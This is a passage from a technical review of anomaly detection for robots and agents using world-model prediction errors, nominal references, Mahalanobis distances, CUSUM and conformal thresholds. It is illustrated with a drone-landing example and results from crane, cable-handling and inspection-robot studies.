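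On recordings of the two-armed robot handling cables, the uncertainty score correctly classified 92.0% of runs and the prediction error 87.9%. Both accepted about 88% of normal runs, but uncertainty caught 95.1% of failures and error caught 87.5%. With only 16 test runs, the gap may be due to chance. Ward and colleagues suggest that a prediction can match an abnormal outcome by luck, while high uncertainty is less likely to arise by accident. On state vectors, however, Haider and colleagues found that using the spread of predictions instead of the error made detection much worse.

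Their uncertainty score also rose during normal attempts to grab a cable, which were rare in the training data. In a second test, a simulated agent pushed a T-shaped block into place. Uncertainty was generally higher when the team recoloured the block (a sensory anomaly) or reduced its friction (a dynamics anomaly).

Separate models use recorded actions. Hristov and colleagues gave three of them the real images from 256 episodes of each task but reversed the actions, and prediction error rose in all three. A delayed camera feed or a stuck motor would cause this kind of mismatch between actions and images.

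A large error does not mean that something impossible has happened. The same researchers made videos of a falling ball that either stopped at the height of a platform or kept falling. The platform was solid in half of the scenes and had an opening in the other half. V-JEPA2, a video model that does not use actions, received the first 12 frames and predicted latents for the other 36. Its average error was higher when the ball stopped, whether the platform was solid or open, so a ball falling through a solid platform produced a lower error than one landing on it.

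A single threshold, set on separate scenes, wrongly flagged about 69% of the physically possible videos. Shifting the colours or darkening the picture throughout a clip slightly lowered the error of a smaller V-JEPA2 model. A drone's detector with the same weakness could give a dirty lens a lower anomaly score than a clean one.

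## Comparing predicted latent states with nominal references

A prediction error of 0.3 may be normal when a drone is flying over waving grass but a sign of an anomaly when it is hovering above a landing pad. To tell these cases apart, a detector needs a nominal reference, a record of the latents or errors that occur when nothing is wrong.

### Building the detector

The drone's designers could build an agent-agnostic detector in five steps:

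1. **Log normal flights.** Run the finished policy under normal conditions and save every image x and executed action a. Set some whole flights aside as reference flights. Splitting the log frame by frame would put nearly identical neighbours in both sets.
2. **Train an encoder and a predictor on the other flights.** The encoder turns each image into a latent, zₜ = f(xₜ). The predictor estimates the next latent from recent latents and actions, ẑₜ = g(zₜ₋ₖ…zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋ₖ…aₜ₋₁). A pretrained vision network can serve as the encoder.
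3. **Store the reference.** Freeze both networks, run them over the reference flights, and keep the latents zₜ and the errors eₜ = zₜ − ẑₜ, or a summary of them.
4. **Predict during deployment.** At each step, predict the next latent from the recent images and the command that the drone has just carried out.
5. **Compute the anomaly score.** Measure how far the prediction, or its error, lies from the reference.

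The reference flights have to be separate from the training flights because a network usually fits its training data better than new data. Suppose the typical error is 0.1 on the training flights and 0.2 on new flights in good conditions. If the reference came from the training flights, the error on an ordinary new flight would typically be twice the reference value. Retraining the encoder also changes all the latents, so the designers would have to rebuild the reference each time.

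### What to compare with what

Step 5 leaves open which quantities the detector compares. The table shows what three possible comparisons should catch and miss on the drone.

| Comparison | Should catch | Can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted latent with arriving latent | A gust that shifts the pad in the image | A flight over strange ground where each frame follows predictably from the last |
| Predicted latent with nominal latents | A command that will take the drone outside the recorded area | A gust or fogged lens, until an image shows it |
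| Error with nominal errors | A slight drift where predictions are usually exact | A fault in a part of the latent where large errors are normal |

The comparisons can complement each other when fog appears. On the first foggy frame, the predictor still predicts a clear pad, so the prediction error is large. A few frames later, the history is foggy too, and the predictor may predict more fog. The prediction error then shrinks, but the predicted latent should now be far from every nominal latent, provided the encoder represents fog.

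*VLA-Corrector* (2026) compares the prediction with what arrives. From the current latent and the executed action, a learned model predicts how the latent will change, and the score measures the angle between the predicted and actual changes:

E = 1 − cos(Δẑ, Δz)

The score is 0 when both changes point the same way and 2 when they point in opposite directions. It ignores their size, so a tailwind that doubled the expected change without changing its direction would score 0. While the drone hovers, both changes are close to zero and their directions may be mostly noise.

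Mittag and colleagues tested a way to detect when an agent enters unfamiliar states with predictable dynamics. They measured how far each state-action pair lay from the nominal pairs and added this distance to their transition score, ACTI. This brought no discernible benefit, but their main anomalies were faults in the readings or controls, which may not have led the agent into such states.

If a detector merges several comparisons into one number, an operator can't tell which of them triggered the alarm. In *Can Predicted Dynamics Exist in the Physical World?*, Barak Or (2026) therefore recommends logging them separately. His monitors check a robot's proposed movements before the robot carries them out, so they need the planner's output. He tested them on 700 normal and 5,250 artificially altered sequences from Push-T, a simulated task in which an agent pushes a T-shaped block into place,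 using pusher and goal positions without images. Merging also made detection worse in this test. The maximum of several different measures had an AUROC of 0.957, compared with 0.982 for the plain prediction error.

### Mahalanobis distance

The Euclidean length of an error treats every number in the latent alike. The Mahalanobis distance also takes account of how much each number normally varies and which numbers vary together. If μ is the mean of the nominal errors and Σ their covariance matrix, the squared distance of a new error e is

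D² = (e − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e − μ).

For example, a latent might have two numbers whose nominal errors average zero and are uncorrelated. The first number is easy to predict and has an error variance of 0.01. The second depends on waving grass and has an error variance of 0.25. The formula then reduces to dividing each squared error by that number's error variance and adding the results.

| Error | Length | Squared Mahalanobis distance |
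|---|---|---|
| (0.3, 0.3) | 0.424 | 0.09/0.01 + 0.09/0.25 = 9.36 |
| (0, 0.42) | 0.420 | 0/0.01 + 0.1764/0.25 = 0.71 |

If the nominal errors are Gaussian, D² follows a chi-square distribution with two degrees of freedom and is below 9.21 for 99% of them. The error (0.3, 0.3) has a D² just above this limit. The error (0, 0.42) is almost as long, but its D² is well below the limit because an error of 0.42 is ordinary for waving grass.

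The distance also accounts for correlations between errors. Suppose two numbers in the latent track the left and right edges of the pad, each with an error variance of 0.01. When the drone drifts a little, both edges move the same way, so their errors have a correlation of 0.9. An error of (0.1, 0.1) then has a squared distance of about 1.05, while an error of (0.1, −0.1) has the same length but a squared distance of 20. The second error means that the pad's width has changed unexpectedly, which ordinary drift would not cause.

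The distance becomes less sensitive to small faults as the latent grows. *LeWorldModel*'s latent has 192 numbers, so the squared distance averages 192 for normal errors and has a 99% limit of about 240. A fault that shifts one of those numbers by five standard deviations raises the average by 25 to 217, which is still below the limit. The same shift in a latent of two numbers would easily exceed that latent's limit. *MEND* (2026), which studies errors in latent world models, found that a small share of the pieces of each latent accounts for a disproportionate share of the total error. Scoring the pieces separately and keeping the largest score would reduce this loss of sensitivity, although more pieces also mean more chances of a false alarm.

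A larger covariance matrix is also harder to estimate. A matrix for 192 numbers has 18,528 distinct entries, and frames from the same flight are so similar that a thousand of them carry far less information than a thousand independent samples. Mittag and colleagues use shrinkage, which makes the estimate more stable by pulling the measured covariance towards a simpler matrix.

Scaling errors by their normal spread doesn't always help. In Or's tests, a residual scaled this way had an AUROC of 0.972, slightly below the unscaled error's 0.982. Scaling gives extra weight to directions that hardly vary in normal operation, which helps only if the anomalies appear in those directions.

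### Other ways to store the reference

A single mean and covariance describe one cloud of points. If the drone approaches the pad from either the north or the south, the latents may form two clouds, with the mean in the empty space between them. A latent at the mean would then have a distance of zero, although no latent from these approaches was near it.

Storing all the nominal latents and measuring the distance to the nearest one avoids this problem. The door-handle detector by Santhanam and colleagues does this with features of arriving images. They chose it partly because it extends easily to new tasks, as a designer can add examples to the store without fitting a new density. But if one faulty frame in the log goes unnoticed, it stays in the store as a normal example, and the detector will accept anything close to it. The same frame would have little effect on a mean and covariance computed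 from thousands of frames.

A density model, such as a normalizing flow, can represent several clouds of nominal latents without storing every example. It assigns each latent a probability density, and a low density gives a high anomaly score. Ward and colleagues note that such models can give anomalous images a high density when the models learn how neighbouring pixels correlate instead of what the images show. Fitting the flow to latents reduces this risk only if the encoder has removed most of that pixel detail.

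The reference can also be a learned prior, which changes at every step with the history. The KL bound by Zollicoffer and colleagues uses a Dreamer agent's prior in this way. Ikram, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *World Model Anomaly Detection with a Latent Linear Prior*, apply a prior of linear form to the problem. In general, a linear latent model predicts

ẑₜ = A zₜ₋₁ + B aₜ₋₁

and treats whatever remains as Gaussian noise with covariance Q. One attraction of linear models is that they show how uncertainty should grow when the detector predicts several steps ahead. If the error covariance after k steps is Σₖ, then

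Σₖ₊₁ = A Σₖ Aᵀ + Q.

For a one-dimensional latent with A = 0.9 and Q = 0.01, the variance is 0.010 after one step, 0.018 after two and 0.025 after three, so an error of 0.3 has a squared distance of 9.0, 5.0 or 3.6 respectively. A non-linear model would usually need a separate set of nominal errors for each prediction horizon. However, touchdown, for example, is far from linear, so normal landings will produce large errors under a linear model unless the encoder learns latents that change almost linearly even then.

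### A reference for each phase of the task

What counts as normal depends on the stage of the landing, and errors are usually larger at touchdown than in mid-air. A single reference for the whole flight has to cover everything that is normal at any stage, so a touchdown view would pass as normal even if it appeared far too early.

Mittag and colleagues keep a separate mean and spread for each time step. When landings vary in length, altitude would indicate the phase better than elapsed time. But if the detector estimates altitude from camera images, a fault in those images can make it select the wrong reference. Dividing 20 reference flights among many narrow phases also leaves few examples in each.

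*Learning a Normal World Model for Few-Shot Boundary-Calibrated Abnormality Detection* (Nie, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lets the reference depend on operating conditions. It monitors aircraft engines using NASA's C-MAPSS benchmark, which consists of sensor readings and has no images or agent. The anomaly score adds three quantities: the model's error in predicting the next readings, its error in reconstructing each sensor from the others, and half the squared distance between the current latent and the centre of the nominal latents. The AUROC was 0.9983 on the benchmark's hardest subset, which has several operating conditions and kinds of fault.

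In a further test, the team replaced the readings from one group of sensors with readings from another normal period. Each reading was still plausible on its own, but the readings were no longer consistent with each other, and the score rose sharply. A similar fault on the drone would be a camera showing a high-altitude view while the altimeter read two metres.

Detectors also differ in how they use the predictor's own uncertainty. Nie and colleagues score a prediction by its negative log-likelihood. For a single number with error r and predicted standard deviation σ, this is, apart from a constant,

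r²/(2σ²) + log σ.

The first term gives an error less weight as the model's uncertainty σ grows, and the second penalizes that uncertainty. With an error of 0.3, the score is 2.20 for σ = 0.1, −0.51 for σ = 0.5 and 1.10 for σ = 3. The score is therefore high when σ is small relative to the error, and also when σ is very large. If a detector only divided errors by σ, a very large σ could mask almost any fault.

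### Ward and colleagues: uncertainty as the score

One of Ward and colleagues' scores is the average standard deviation that their world model predicts, and it does not include the error. The detector compares this score with the averages from held-out normal runs.

The training loss has four parts, which reward the model for producing images that look right, predicting the next latent accurately, giving the true latent a high probability, and keeping the predicted distributions close to a standard Gaussian. Training starts with predictions one step ahead and doubles the distance every 16 passes through the data, up to 32 steps. The training data contains only normal runs, so nothing in training directly teaches the model to be uncertain about abnormal inputs, but the experiments show that it does become uncertain.

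The team first tested this on Push-T, where a learned policy controlled the agent. The detector received 128×128-pixel images, the agent's position and its actions, but did not read the policy. After training on 1,028 normal runs, it scored 512 new normal runs and 2,048 runs with a disturbance. The disturbed runs were split equally among four changes: an orange block, a green block, half the usual friction, and no friction. Uncertainty was generally higher under all four, but the paper shows this only in histograms and gives no detection rates.

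The other test used a real two-armed robot plugging in cables in a data centre. A technician more than 7,000 miles away controlled it, so there was no learned policy to read. The detector used the two gripper cameras, 52 numbers describing the robot's state and 41 describing its actions. The team had 97 normal runs, each between 18 seconds and 3 minutes long. They used 83 to train and validate the model, and the other 14, along with nine failed runs, to set and test the thresholds. In most failures the robot dropped the cable.

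To judge a run, the detector smooths its scores over the last 50 steps, takes the highest smoothed value and compares it with a threshold set by conformal calibration. The results therefore show whether it flagged a failed run but not how quickly. The team repeated the test with 32 random divisions of the 14 normal runs. On average, the uncertainty score classified 92.0% of runs correctly and the normalizing flow 89.3%, but each figure had a standard deviation of more than 6 points. The uncertainty score needed a trainable network with only about a twentieth of the flow's parameters. A measure of how smoothly the robot moved caught 25.3% of failures, about the same as assigning scores at random.

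In one failed run, the uncertainty score rose quickly before the robot dropped the cable, while the grippers still appeared to hold it. Ward and colleagues suggest that this happened because the normal runs did not include that combination of states and actions. Once the cable had fallen out of view, the score returned to its normal level, since empty grippers also appear in normal runs. An operator who checked only the current score would wrongly conclude that the robot had recovered.

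### AWARE: inferred dynamics and prediction error

Prediction error shows that something has changed but does not identify the change. The crane monitor AWARE, by Beddow and colleagues, also estimates the machine's hidden properties. Its inputs are estimated joint positions and operator commands, so it has no image latents, and it does not access a policy.

The team trained the detector entirely in simulation, randomly varying the strength and inertia of the crane's three motors and the mass of the payload. One network encodes the true values of these properties as a latent. A second network learns to infer the same latent from the last 64 steps of movement and commands, the only data the detector has on the real crane. A world model uses the inferred latent to predict the crane's movement.

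After training, the detector needs only a few normal runs of the real crane, ten in the experiments, as its nominal reference. It then computes two Mahalanobis distances:

- **Dynamics score**: how far the inferred properties lie from those in the reference runs.
- **Prediction score**: how far the recent prediction error lies from the errors in the reference runs. The detector first divides the error by the model's predicted standard deviation and averages it over 20 steps.

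The detector raises an alarm when either score crosses its own threshold. For the prediction score, the world model uses the latent from the reference runs instead of the current estimate. The current estimate could adapt to a weak motor, so that the model predicts the crane's sluggish movement correctly and the fault stays hidden. Using the current estimate lowered one version's average precision from 0.90 to 0.81 on accurate measurements and from 0.59 to 0.50 on camera estimates. Average precision summarizes how many alarms are correct as the threshold varies. A perfect detector would get 1, and random scores reached 0.17 on this test.

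Five people operated the crane for a total of 240 runs. Eighty were normal, 40 included a blow to the payload or cable, and in 120 one of the motors ran at 75%, 50%, 25% or 0% of its normal speed. A normal run counted as correct only if the detector raised no alarm, and a faulty run only if the alarm came during the fault. The table gives the average precision of AWARE's transformer version with accurate motion capture and with cameras alone.

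| Score | Motion capture | Cameras only |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 0.87 | 0.46 |
| Dynamics | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Both | 0.93 | 0.77 |

The prediction score was better than the dynamics score with accurate data but lost almost half its average precision with noisy camera estimates. The dynamics score was less affected by the noise, probably because it draws on a longer history, but its estimate took about 80 steps, or four seconds, to settle after a fault began. The best competing method, which also used both kinds of score, reached 0.90 with motion capture and 0.61 with cameras.

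The two scores also caught different faults. The dynamics score did best on motors at 75% and 50%, which were within its training range. It caught fewer faults when a motor stopped than when one ran at 25%, even though a stopped motor is more serious. The prediction score improved as the motors weakened and was much better at catching blows. This explains why raising an alarm when either score crossed its threshold worked best. With cameras alone, average precision fell from about 0.77 to 0.70 when both scores had to cross their thresholds, and to 0.66 when the team added the scores. These averages cover both versions of AWARE.

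Beddow and colleagues also compared ways of measuring distance from the reference, again averaged over both versions and with an alarm from either score.

| Distance | Motion capture | Cameras only |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of absolute differences | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| Euclidean | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Euclidean, each number scaled by its spread | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.92 | 0.77 |

Nearly all the improvement came from scaling each number by its normal spread, and accounting for correlations added very little. A designer with few reference runs could therefore leave out the correlations, which are the hardest part of the covariance to estimate.

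The dynamics latent also helped locate faults. Using camera estimates, AWARE identified the weakened motor in 88% of cases. To apply the method to the drone, the designers would need a simulator that can vary relevant properties such as wind and battery weight. The method also assumes that conditions stay fixed after the reference runs, so the team warns that a harmless move to new terrain could set off alarms.

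### Jing and Boularias: checking a plan before acting

A detector can compare a predicted latent with nominal latents before the agent acts. Jing and Boularias use this to keep a planner away from situations that its world model doesn't know. The planner, which takes the place of a policy network, tries many random sequences of actions and predicts the latents that would follow from each. A variational autoencoder, an autoencoder that encodes its input as a probability distribution, then tries to reconstruct every predicted latent. The planner looks for the sequence with the lowest total cost:

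cost = distance from the final latent to the goal + w × sum of the reconstruction errors

The weight w determines how strongly the planner avoids unfamiliar states. The autoencoder learned from the same images as the world model, so it should reconstruct latents poorly in situations where the world model had little training data.

The team tested the planner on images of a simulated robot arm that pushed small particles, pushed a rope or moved a cloth. The world models learned from random actions, with 1,000 runs for the rope and 100 for each of the other tasks. The table shows how far the objects ended up from their goal positions, averaged over five scenes, so lower is better.

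| Task | No check (w = 0) | w = 0.125 | w = 0.25 | w = 0.375 | w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particles | 0.391 | 0.422 | 0.362 | 0.366 | 0.388 |
| Rope | 1.394 | 1.014 | 1.146 | 1.168 | 1.297 |
| Cloth | 9.228 | 7.401 | 5.372 | 8.246 | 6.109 |

The check helped at every weight on the rope and cloth, and at three of the four weights on the particles. But the paper's main comparison uses the best weight for each task, and with only five scenes, some of that gain may be luck.

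Comparing predictions only with nominal latents can miss errors, because a wrong prediction can still look normal. In a simulated maze example from *MEND*, a world model predicted an agent's path without receiving new images, and by step 17 the imagined agent had reached a part of the maze that the real one never visits. The predicted latent was still plausible, and the error could be detected only from the real images. A planner may even favor such errors, since it searches for the predictions with the lowest cost.

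An outside detector can predict the result of the command the drone has just received, but to predict further ahead it would have to guess the next commands or obtain the agent's plan.

### The Jacobian-centroid monitor

The other detectors compare latents or their errors. Walker, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2026), in *Behavioral Monitoring of JEPA World Models with Jacobian Centroids*, instead compare how sensitive part of a network is to its inputs. The Jacobian J of a network is a table showing how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. For each input, the centroid adds up the effects on all the outputs:

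c = Jᵀ 1,

where 1 is a list of ones. Suppose a small network takes inputs u and v and produces 2u + v and u − v. A small increase in u raises the outputs by 2 and 1 times that amount, which makes 3 in total. An increase in v raises one output and lowers the other equally, which makes 0. The centroid is (3, 0) whatever the values of u and v, although the outputs themselves vary. A larger network behaves roughly like many such formulas joined together, so its centroid indicates which formula is at work.

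Walker and colleagues applied this to *LeWorldModel*. They compute the predictor's centroid for both the predicted latent and the actual latent, and score the match by the angle between the two centroids. The monitor relies on the world model that the agent uses to plan, so it isn't agent-agnostic. Designers could compute the same score on a separate model trained from logs, but the team did not test this.

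The experiments used images from Push-T and TwoRoom, a simple navigation task. The planner succeeded in 88% of runs on Push-T and 84% on TwoRoom when goals were 25 steps away, but in 19% and 35% when goals were 75 steps away. The table gives the AUROC for telling failed runs from successful ones.

| Signal | Push-T, 25 steps | Push-T, 75 steps | TwoRoom, 25 steps | TwoRoom, 75 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
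| Match between centroids | 0.863 | 0.914 | 0.910 | 0.913 |
| Match between latents | 0.876 | 0.910 | 0.756 | 0.817 |
| Reconstruction error against expert runs | 0.592 | 0.632 | 0.700 | 0.776 |
| Distance from predicted end to goal | 0.782 | 0.947 | 0.971 | 0.945 |

The centroids were clearly better than the latents on TwoRoom and about equal to them on Push-T. Both did much better than reconstruction error, which measures how much the network's activity differs from the expert runs. But the plain distance between the predicted end of the plan and the goal beat the centroid match in three of the four columns. The centroid match also worked best in the predictor's early layers on Push-T but in its last layer on TwoRoom, so a designer with only nominal data would have no obvious way to choose the layer.

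These tests concern plans that fail because the goal is too far away. The camera and the world's dynamics stay unchanged, so the tests provide little evidence about sensory or dynamics anomalies. The monitor's most practical use was checking plans before execution. A threshold on a related centroid score, set using runs with near goals, flagged 72 of the 250 distant-goal runs on Push-T, and none of the 72 had reached its goal. When the team gave those runs a goal 50 steps away, 26.4% succeeded. The check raised no false alarms on near goals in Push-T and flagged 1% of them in TwoRoom.

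### Changing the policy

Santhanam and colleagues call their door-handle detector "policy-agnostic", which is close to calling it agent-agnostic. They mean that it works however the policy was trained. They ruled out comparing a policy's successive plans because this would assume a particular type of policy, and they chose not to learn a dynamics model so that the detector would be easier to add to large existing policies.

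However, the detector's encoder is fine-tuned on runs of the policy it will monitor, and its nominal reference comes from runs of that policy too. A detector fitted to one policy may therefore not work for another, even though the method can be applied to any policy. The two demonstrations, one with a reinforcement learning policy and one with Octo, also used different robots and tasks, so they can't isolate the effect of changing the policy.

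A direct test would be to fit a detector to one policy's runs, replace the policy with another that performs the same task equally well, and leave the detector unchanged. The false alarm rate in normal conditions would show how much the detector depended on the old policy's behavior, and injected faults would show whether it could still detect anomalies. Santhanam et al., Ward et al. and Beddow et al. did not run this test. Mittag et al. fitted a new detector to each of their ten policies per environment, so their results show that the method works across policies but don't show that a detector fitted to one policy works on another.

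AWARE provides some indirect evidence. Its networks were trained on a simulated crane that moved at random, swung back and forth or stood still, and then monitored a real crane operated by people, so the predictor coped with a large change in how actions were chosen. But the reference runs came from the same group of operators as the test runs, and the inputs were joint positions instead of image latents.

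A new policy would probably affect a detector's nominal reference and its predictor differently. If the policy takes the drone to unfamiliar views, a reference of nominal latents would flag them even if the prediction errors stayed normal. The errors would stay normal only if the training log included similar commands, and a policy that always gives the same command in the same situation provides little variety. Adding flights with varied commands to the log, as AWARE did in simulation, should make the predictor less dependent on one policy.

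The designers could then keep the encoder and predictor after a policy update and replace only the reference. Ten runs were enough for the crane, although image latents may need more. Someone would have to check that the new policy was flying well during those runs, because the detector would treat any fault in them as normal.

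## Turning scores into alarms and responses

The drone's detector produces a score at every step, and its designers have to decide which scores should raise an alarm and how the drone should respond. The obvious rule is to raise an alarm when a score exceeds a threshold. Even if only 1% of nominal scores exceed it, a normal flight of 1,000 steps sets off ten false alarms on average.

If the steps were independent, only about one normal flight in 23,000 would pass without an alarm. Real scores are correlated, so false alarms come in bunches. A patch of glare, for example, might keep the score high for 20 steps in a row. If all false alarms came in random bursts of this length, there would be on average one burst every two flights, and about 60% of flights would have no alarm. The average would still be ten false alarms per flight, because each step would still have a 1% chance of exceeding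 the threshold. An operator cares mostly about how many flights an alarm interrupts, which the per-step rate alone doesn't determine.

### Percentiles, maxima and runs

The simplest rules compare each score Aₜ with a fixed threshold τ. In *OOD-RL-Bench*, most detectors set τ at a high percentile of the nominal scores, but PEDM uses their maximum:

τ = max Aₜ over all held-out nominal steps.

With 20 similar nominal flights, the highest score of a 21st flight has a one in 21 chance of being the highest of all. The maximum rule would therefore interrupt about 5% of normal flights. It becomes stricter as the designers collect more flights, and one unnoticed fault in the log can push τ too high to catch anything. (The KL bound has no such threshold to tune.)

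Another rule waits for m high scores in a row:

alarm at step t if min(Aₜ₋ₘ₊₁, …, Aₜ) > τ.

If errors are independent across steps, requiring three consecutive flagged steps (m = 3) before raising an alarm reduces a 1% false-alarm chance per step to one in a million. But if false alarms come in bursts of 20 steps, the rule only shortens each burst to 18 and interrupts just as many flights. It also delays every true alarm by at least two steps and raises no alarm for a single dropped frame.

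### CUSUM

A small, lasting fault may never produce one extreme score. The cumulative sum method (CUSUM), which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds up small excesses until they amount to strong evidence:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + Aₜ − μ − k), with S₀ = 0.

Here μ is the mean nominal score and k is the slack, an allowance for ordinary variation. The detector raises an alarm when Sₜ reaches a level h. In normal operation, the score terms lower the sum by k per step on average. The zero in the formula keeps the sum from becoming negative, which would delay the alarm after a later fault.

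Suppose μ = 1.0, k = 0.25 and h = 5. A lasting shift in the score from 1.0 to 1.5 adds 1.5 − 1.0 − 0.25 = 0.25 per step, so the sum reaches 5 after 20 steps. The table ignores noise and starts each sum at zero.

| Score after the shift | Added per step | Steps to the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | −0.05 | No alarm |
| 1.5 | 0.25 | 20 |
| 2.0 | 0.75 | 7 |
| 3.0 | 1.75 | 3 |

A single frame with a score of 5.0 would raise the sum to only 3.75, and the sum would return to zero over the next 15 steps. The slack therefore determines which shifts the detector ignores, and the level determines how far the sum must rise before other shifts trigger an alarm.

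DEXTER+C applies CUSUM to DEXTER's scores. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* records the highest sum in each held-out nominal episode and sets the alarm threshold h to a percentile of these maxima, aiming for false alarms in 1% of episodes. The tests used state vectors and no policy internals. When pure noise became correlated from one step to the next, DEXTER+C took 20 steps on average to raise an alarm, while the same rule applied to PEDM's scores never raised one. On severe ordinary faults in the pole-balancing task, PEDM with CUSUM raised an alarm within 1 to 3 steps, while DEXTER+C needed at least 50.

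DEXTER+C has no slack, so even in normal operation its sum wanders and tends to grow over a long episode. An alarm level h chosen on short episodes would therefore be too low for longer ones. The published algorithm also resets the sum to zero whenever it turns negative during deployment, but not while choosing h. Resetting can only make the sum larger, so a detector that follows the algorithm exactly could exceed its 1% target.

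CUSUM can't make up for a poor anomaly score. Danesh and Fern's RIQN had high false alarm rates even with CUSUM. *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection* also reports that predicting further ahead added delay without reducing these false alarms. In *OOD-RL-Bench*, which used state vectors from a lunar lander, the CUSUM detector's average AUROC was 0.495, about the same as guessing, even though several of the faults were lasting shifts.

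Designers must also decide what to do with the sum after an alarm. *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) resets it to zero so that the detector can catch a second anomaly on the same drive. It also sets a separate alarm level for each driving mode, which detected anomalies sooner than a single level did, with an equal or lower false alarm rate.

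### Calibrating on whole episodes

Conformal calibration sets a threshold with a guaranteed limit on false alarms, whatever the distribution of the scores. Camera-based detectors have used conformal methods since at least 2020, when *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* tested such a detector on an emergency braking system in a driving simulator.

The version that suits the drone treats a whole flight as one example. For each nominal flight i, the designers record only the highest score,

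Mᵢ = max over t of Aₜ in flight i.

They sort the n maxima from smallest to largest and, for a target false alarm rate α, use number

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

as the threshold, where the brackets mean rounding up. (This k is a position in the list, unrelated to the slack in CUSUM.) With 99 nominal flights and a 5% target, k = 100 × 0.95 = 95, so the threshold is the 95th smallest maximum.

The 5% limit follows from counting ranks. Suppose a new normal flight is exchangeable with the 99 old ones, meaning that every order of the 100 flights is equally likely. Its maximum score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It exceeds the threshold only if its rank is 96 or higher, which has a probability of 5%. Ties can only lower this probability. Since the threshold applies to the highest score of the flight, the chance of any false alarm during the flight is at most 5%, however correlated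 its steps are.

A 5% target needs at least 19 flights, a 1% target 99 and a 0.5% target 199. With fewer flights, k comes out as n + 1, but there are only n maxima. *ENCP* (2026), which applies the method to robots that navigate by written instructions, sets the threshold to infinity in this case. The drone's detector would then never raise an alarm. These flights, like the reference flights, have to be separate from the flights used to fit the detector.

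A single threshold for the whole flight must be high enough for its hardest moment, such as touchdown. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) therefore calls this method simple but conservative, and also describes a threshold that varies with time. The varying threshold is the average nominal score at each step plus a margin based on the largest deviation in each calibration run.

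### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee limits false alarms on normal flights that are exchangeable with the calibration flights, but it doesn't limit missed anomalies. Even a useless detector that produced random scores could have the same guarantee.

The guarantee also no longer holds if what counts as a normal flight changes. Ward and colleagues list new environmental conditions, different operator behaviour, worn hardware and drifting sensors as possible causes. A new policy or landing site would require new calibration flights. Longer flights have more chances to produce a high score, and the version of the guarantee that Agia proves covers only new runs up to a fixed maximum length.

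The 5% is also an average over all the calibration sets the designers could have collected. With 99 flights, a single threshold's true false alarm rate is typically within about two percentage points of the target, but with few flights it varies much more. Ward and colleagues had seven calibration runs for their cable-handling robot and a 15% false alarm target. In that case the formula sets the threshold at the largest of the seven maxima, which gives an expected acceptance rate of 7 in 8, or 87.5%. Their main score accepted 87.9% of normal runs on average, but with a standard deviation of 17 points between random splits of the data.

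Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, tested such thresholds on simulated robot tasks. Their detector reads hidden activations of a policy that acts from camera images, so it isn't agent-agnostic, but the calibration works the same way. On familiar tasks, thresholds based on episode maxima met the false alarm target in 57% to 71% of 14 runs, depending on the target. This is compatible with the guarantee, which applies to the average rate across calibration sets, so the rate for a particular set will often be too high. On new tasks, the thresholds met the target in at most 21% of runs. By contrast, *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) reports that scores on successful runs stayed similar on new tasks, though it notes that exchangeability holds only approximately there.

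Podolinsky and colleagues also tried a stricter procedure, which limits both false alarms and missed failures and gives no threshold when the data can't support both limits. At most targets, it gave no threshold in 4 to 7 of the 14 runs. When it did give one, both limits held in every run on familiar tasks, and the false alarm limit held in 40% to 86% of runs on new tasks. The procedure needs labelled failures, which the drone's designers don't have.

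### Two thresholds for an inspection robot

If some failures have been recorded, a detector can do more than separate normal observations from abnormal ones. *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection* (Ho, Ginting and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor for a robot that reads gauges at industrial sites. A person steers the robot's camera, and the monitor uses only the video, not actions or policy internals.

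The team trained one world model on 14 videos of successful readings and another on 14 videos of known failures, such as a gauge that is partly hidden or seen from a bad angle. Each model predicts the next frame, and the highest prediction error in a video is its score. The team set one threshold using 45 other successes and the second using 37 other failures. The two results together give the label:

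| Unusual for the success model | Unusual for the failure model | Label |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Success |
| Yes | No | Known failure |
| Yes | Yes | Anomaly |

The test set had 45 successes, 37 known failures and 53 anomalies, which included glare, shadows and blur. These are the shares that the monitor labelled correctly when it measured prediction error in latent space:

| Threshold | Successes | Known failures | Anomalies |
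|---|---|---|---|
| 90th percentile of calibration maxima | 91% | 92% | 91% |
| 95th percentile | 76% | 89% | 77% |
| Largest calibration maximum | 9% | 0% | 0% |

Raising the thresholds hurt results for every class, because a video has to look unusual to the failure model to be labeled a success. With only one threshold, raising it would have helped the normal videos. At the highest setting, most videos exceeded neither threshold and got no label. Ho and colleagues recommend the 90% setting because it did best on these test videos, so its accuracy may be somewhat lower on new ones. They don't claim a conformal guarantee, since they can't assume that calibration and deployment videos are exchangeable.

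The robot's response depends on the label. After a success, a four-legged Spot robot waited for the next command, and after a known failure, it added the gauge to a list to revisit. If the image was blurry because the gauge was far away, the robot zoomed in and tried again. The team demonstrated these responses but did not measure how many readings they saved. Each classification took about three minutes, which is acceptable for reading a gauge but far too slow for landing a drone. The delay was mostly because the models ran on a remote computer.

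### How many alarms are real

A false alarm rate of 5% can still mean that most alarms are false. Podolinsky and colleagues use Bayes' rule to work out the probability that an alarm is real. If π is the share of episodes with a fault, TPR the share of those that the detector catches and FPR the share of normal episodes with a false alarm, then

P(fault | alarm) = π·TPR / (π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR).

Suppose 1 in 100 drone flights has a fault and the detector catches 90% of them. In 10,000 flights, it raises 90 true alarms and, at a 5% false alarm rate, 495 false ones, so only 15% of its alarms are real. If every alarm makes the drone abort its landing, the detector is worthwhile only if the benefit of aborting a faulty landing is more than 5.5 times the harm of a needless abort. If the false alarm rate were 0.5% and the detector still caught 90% of faults, 65% of its alarms would be real.

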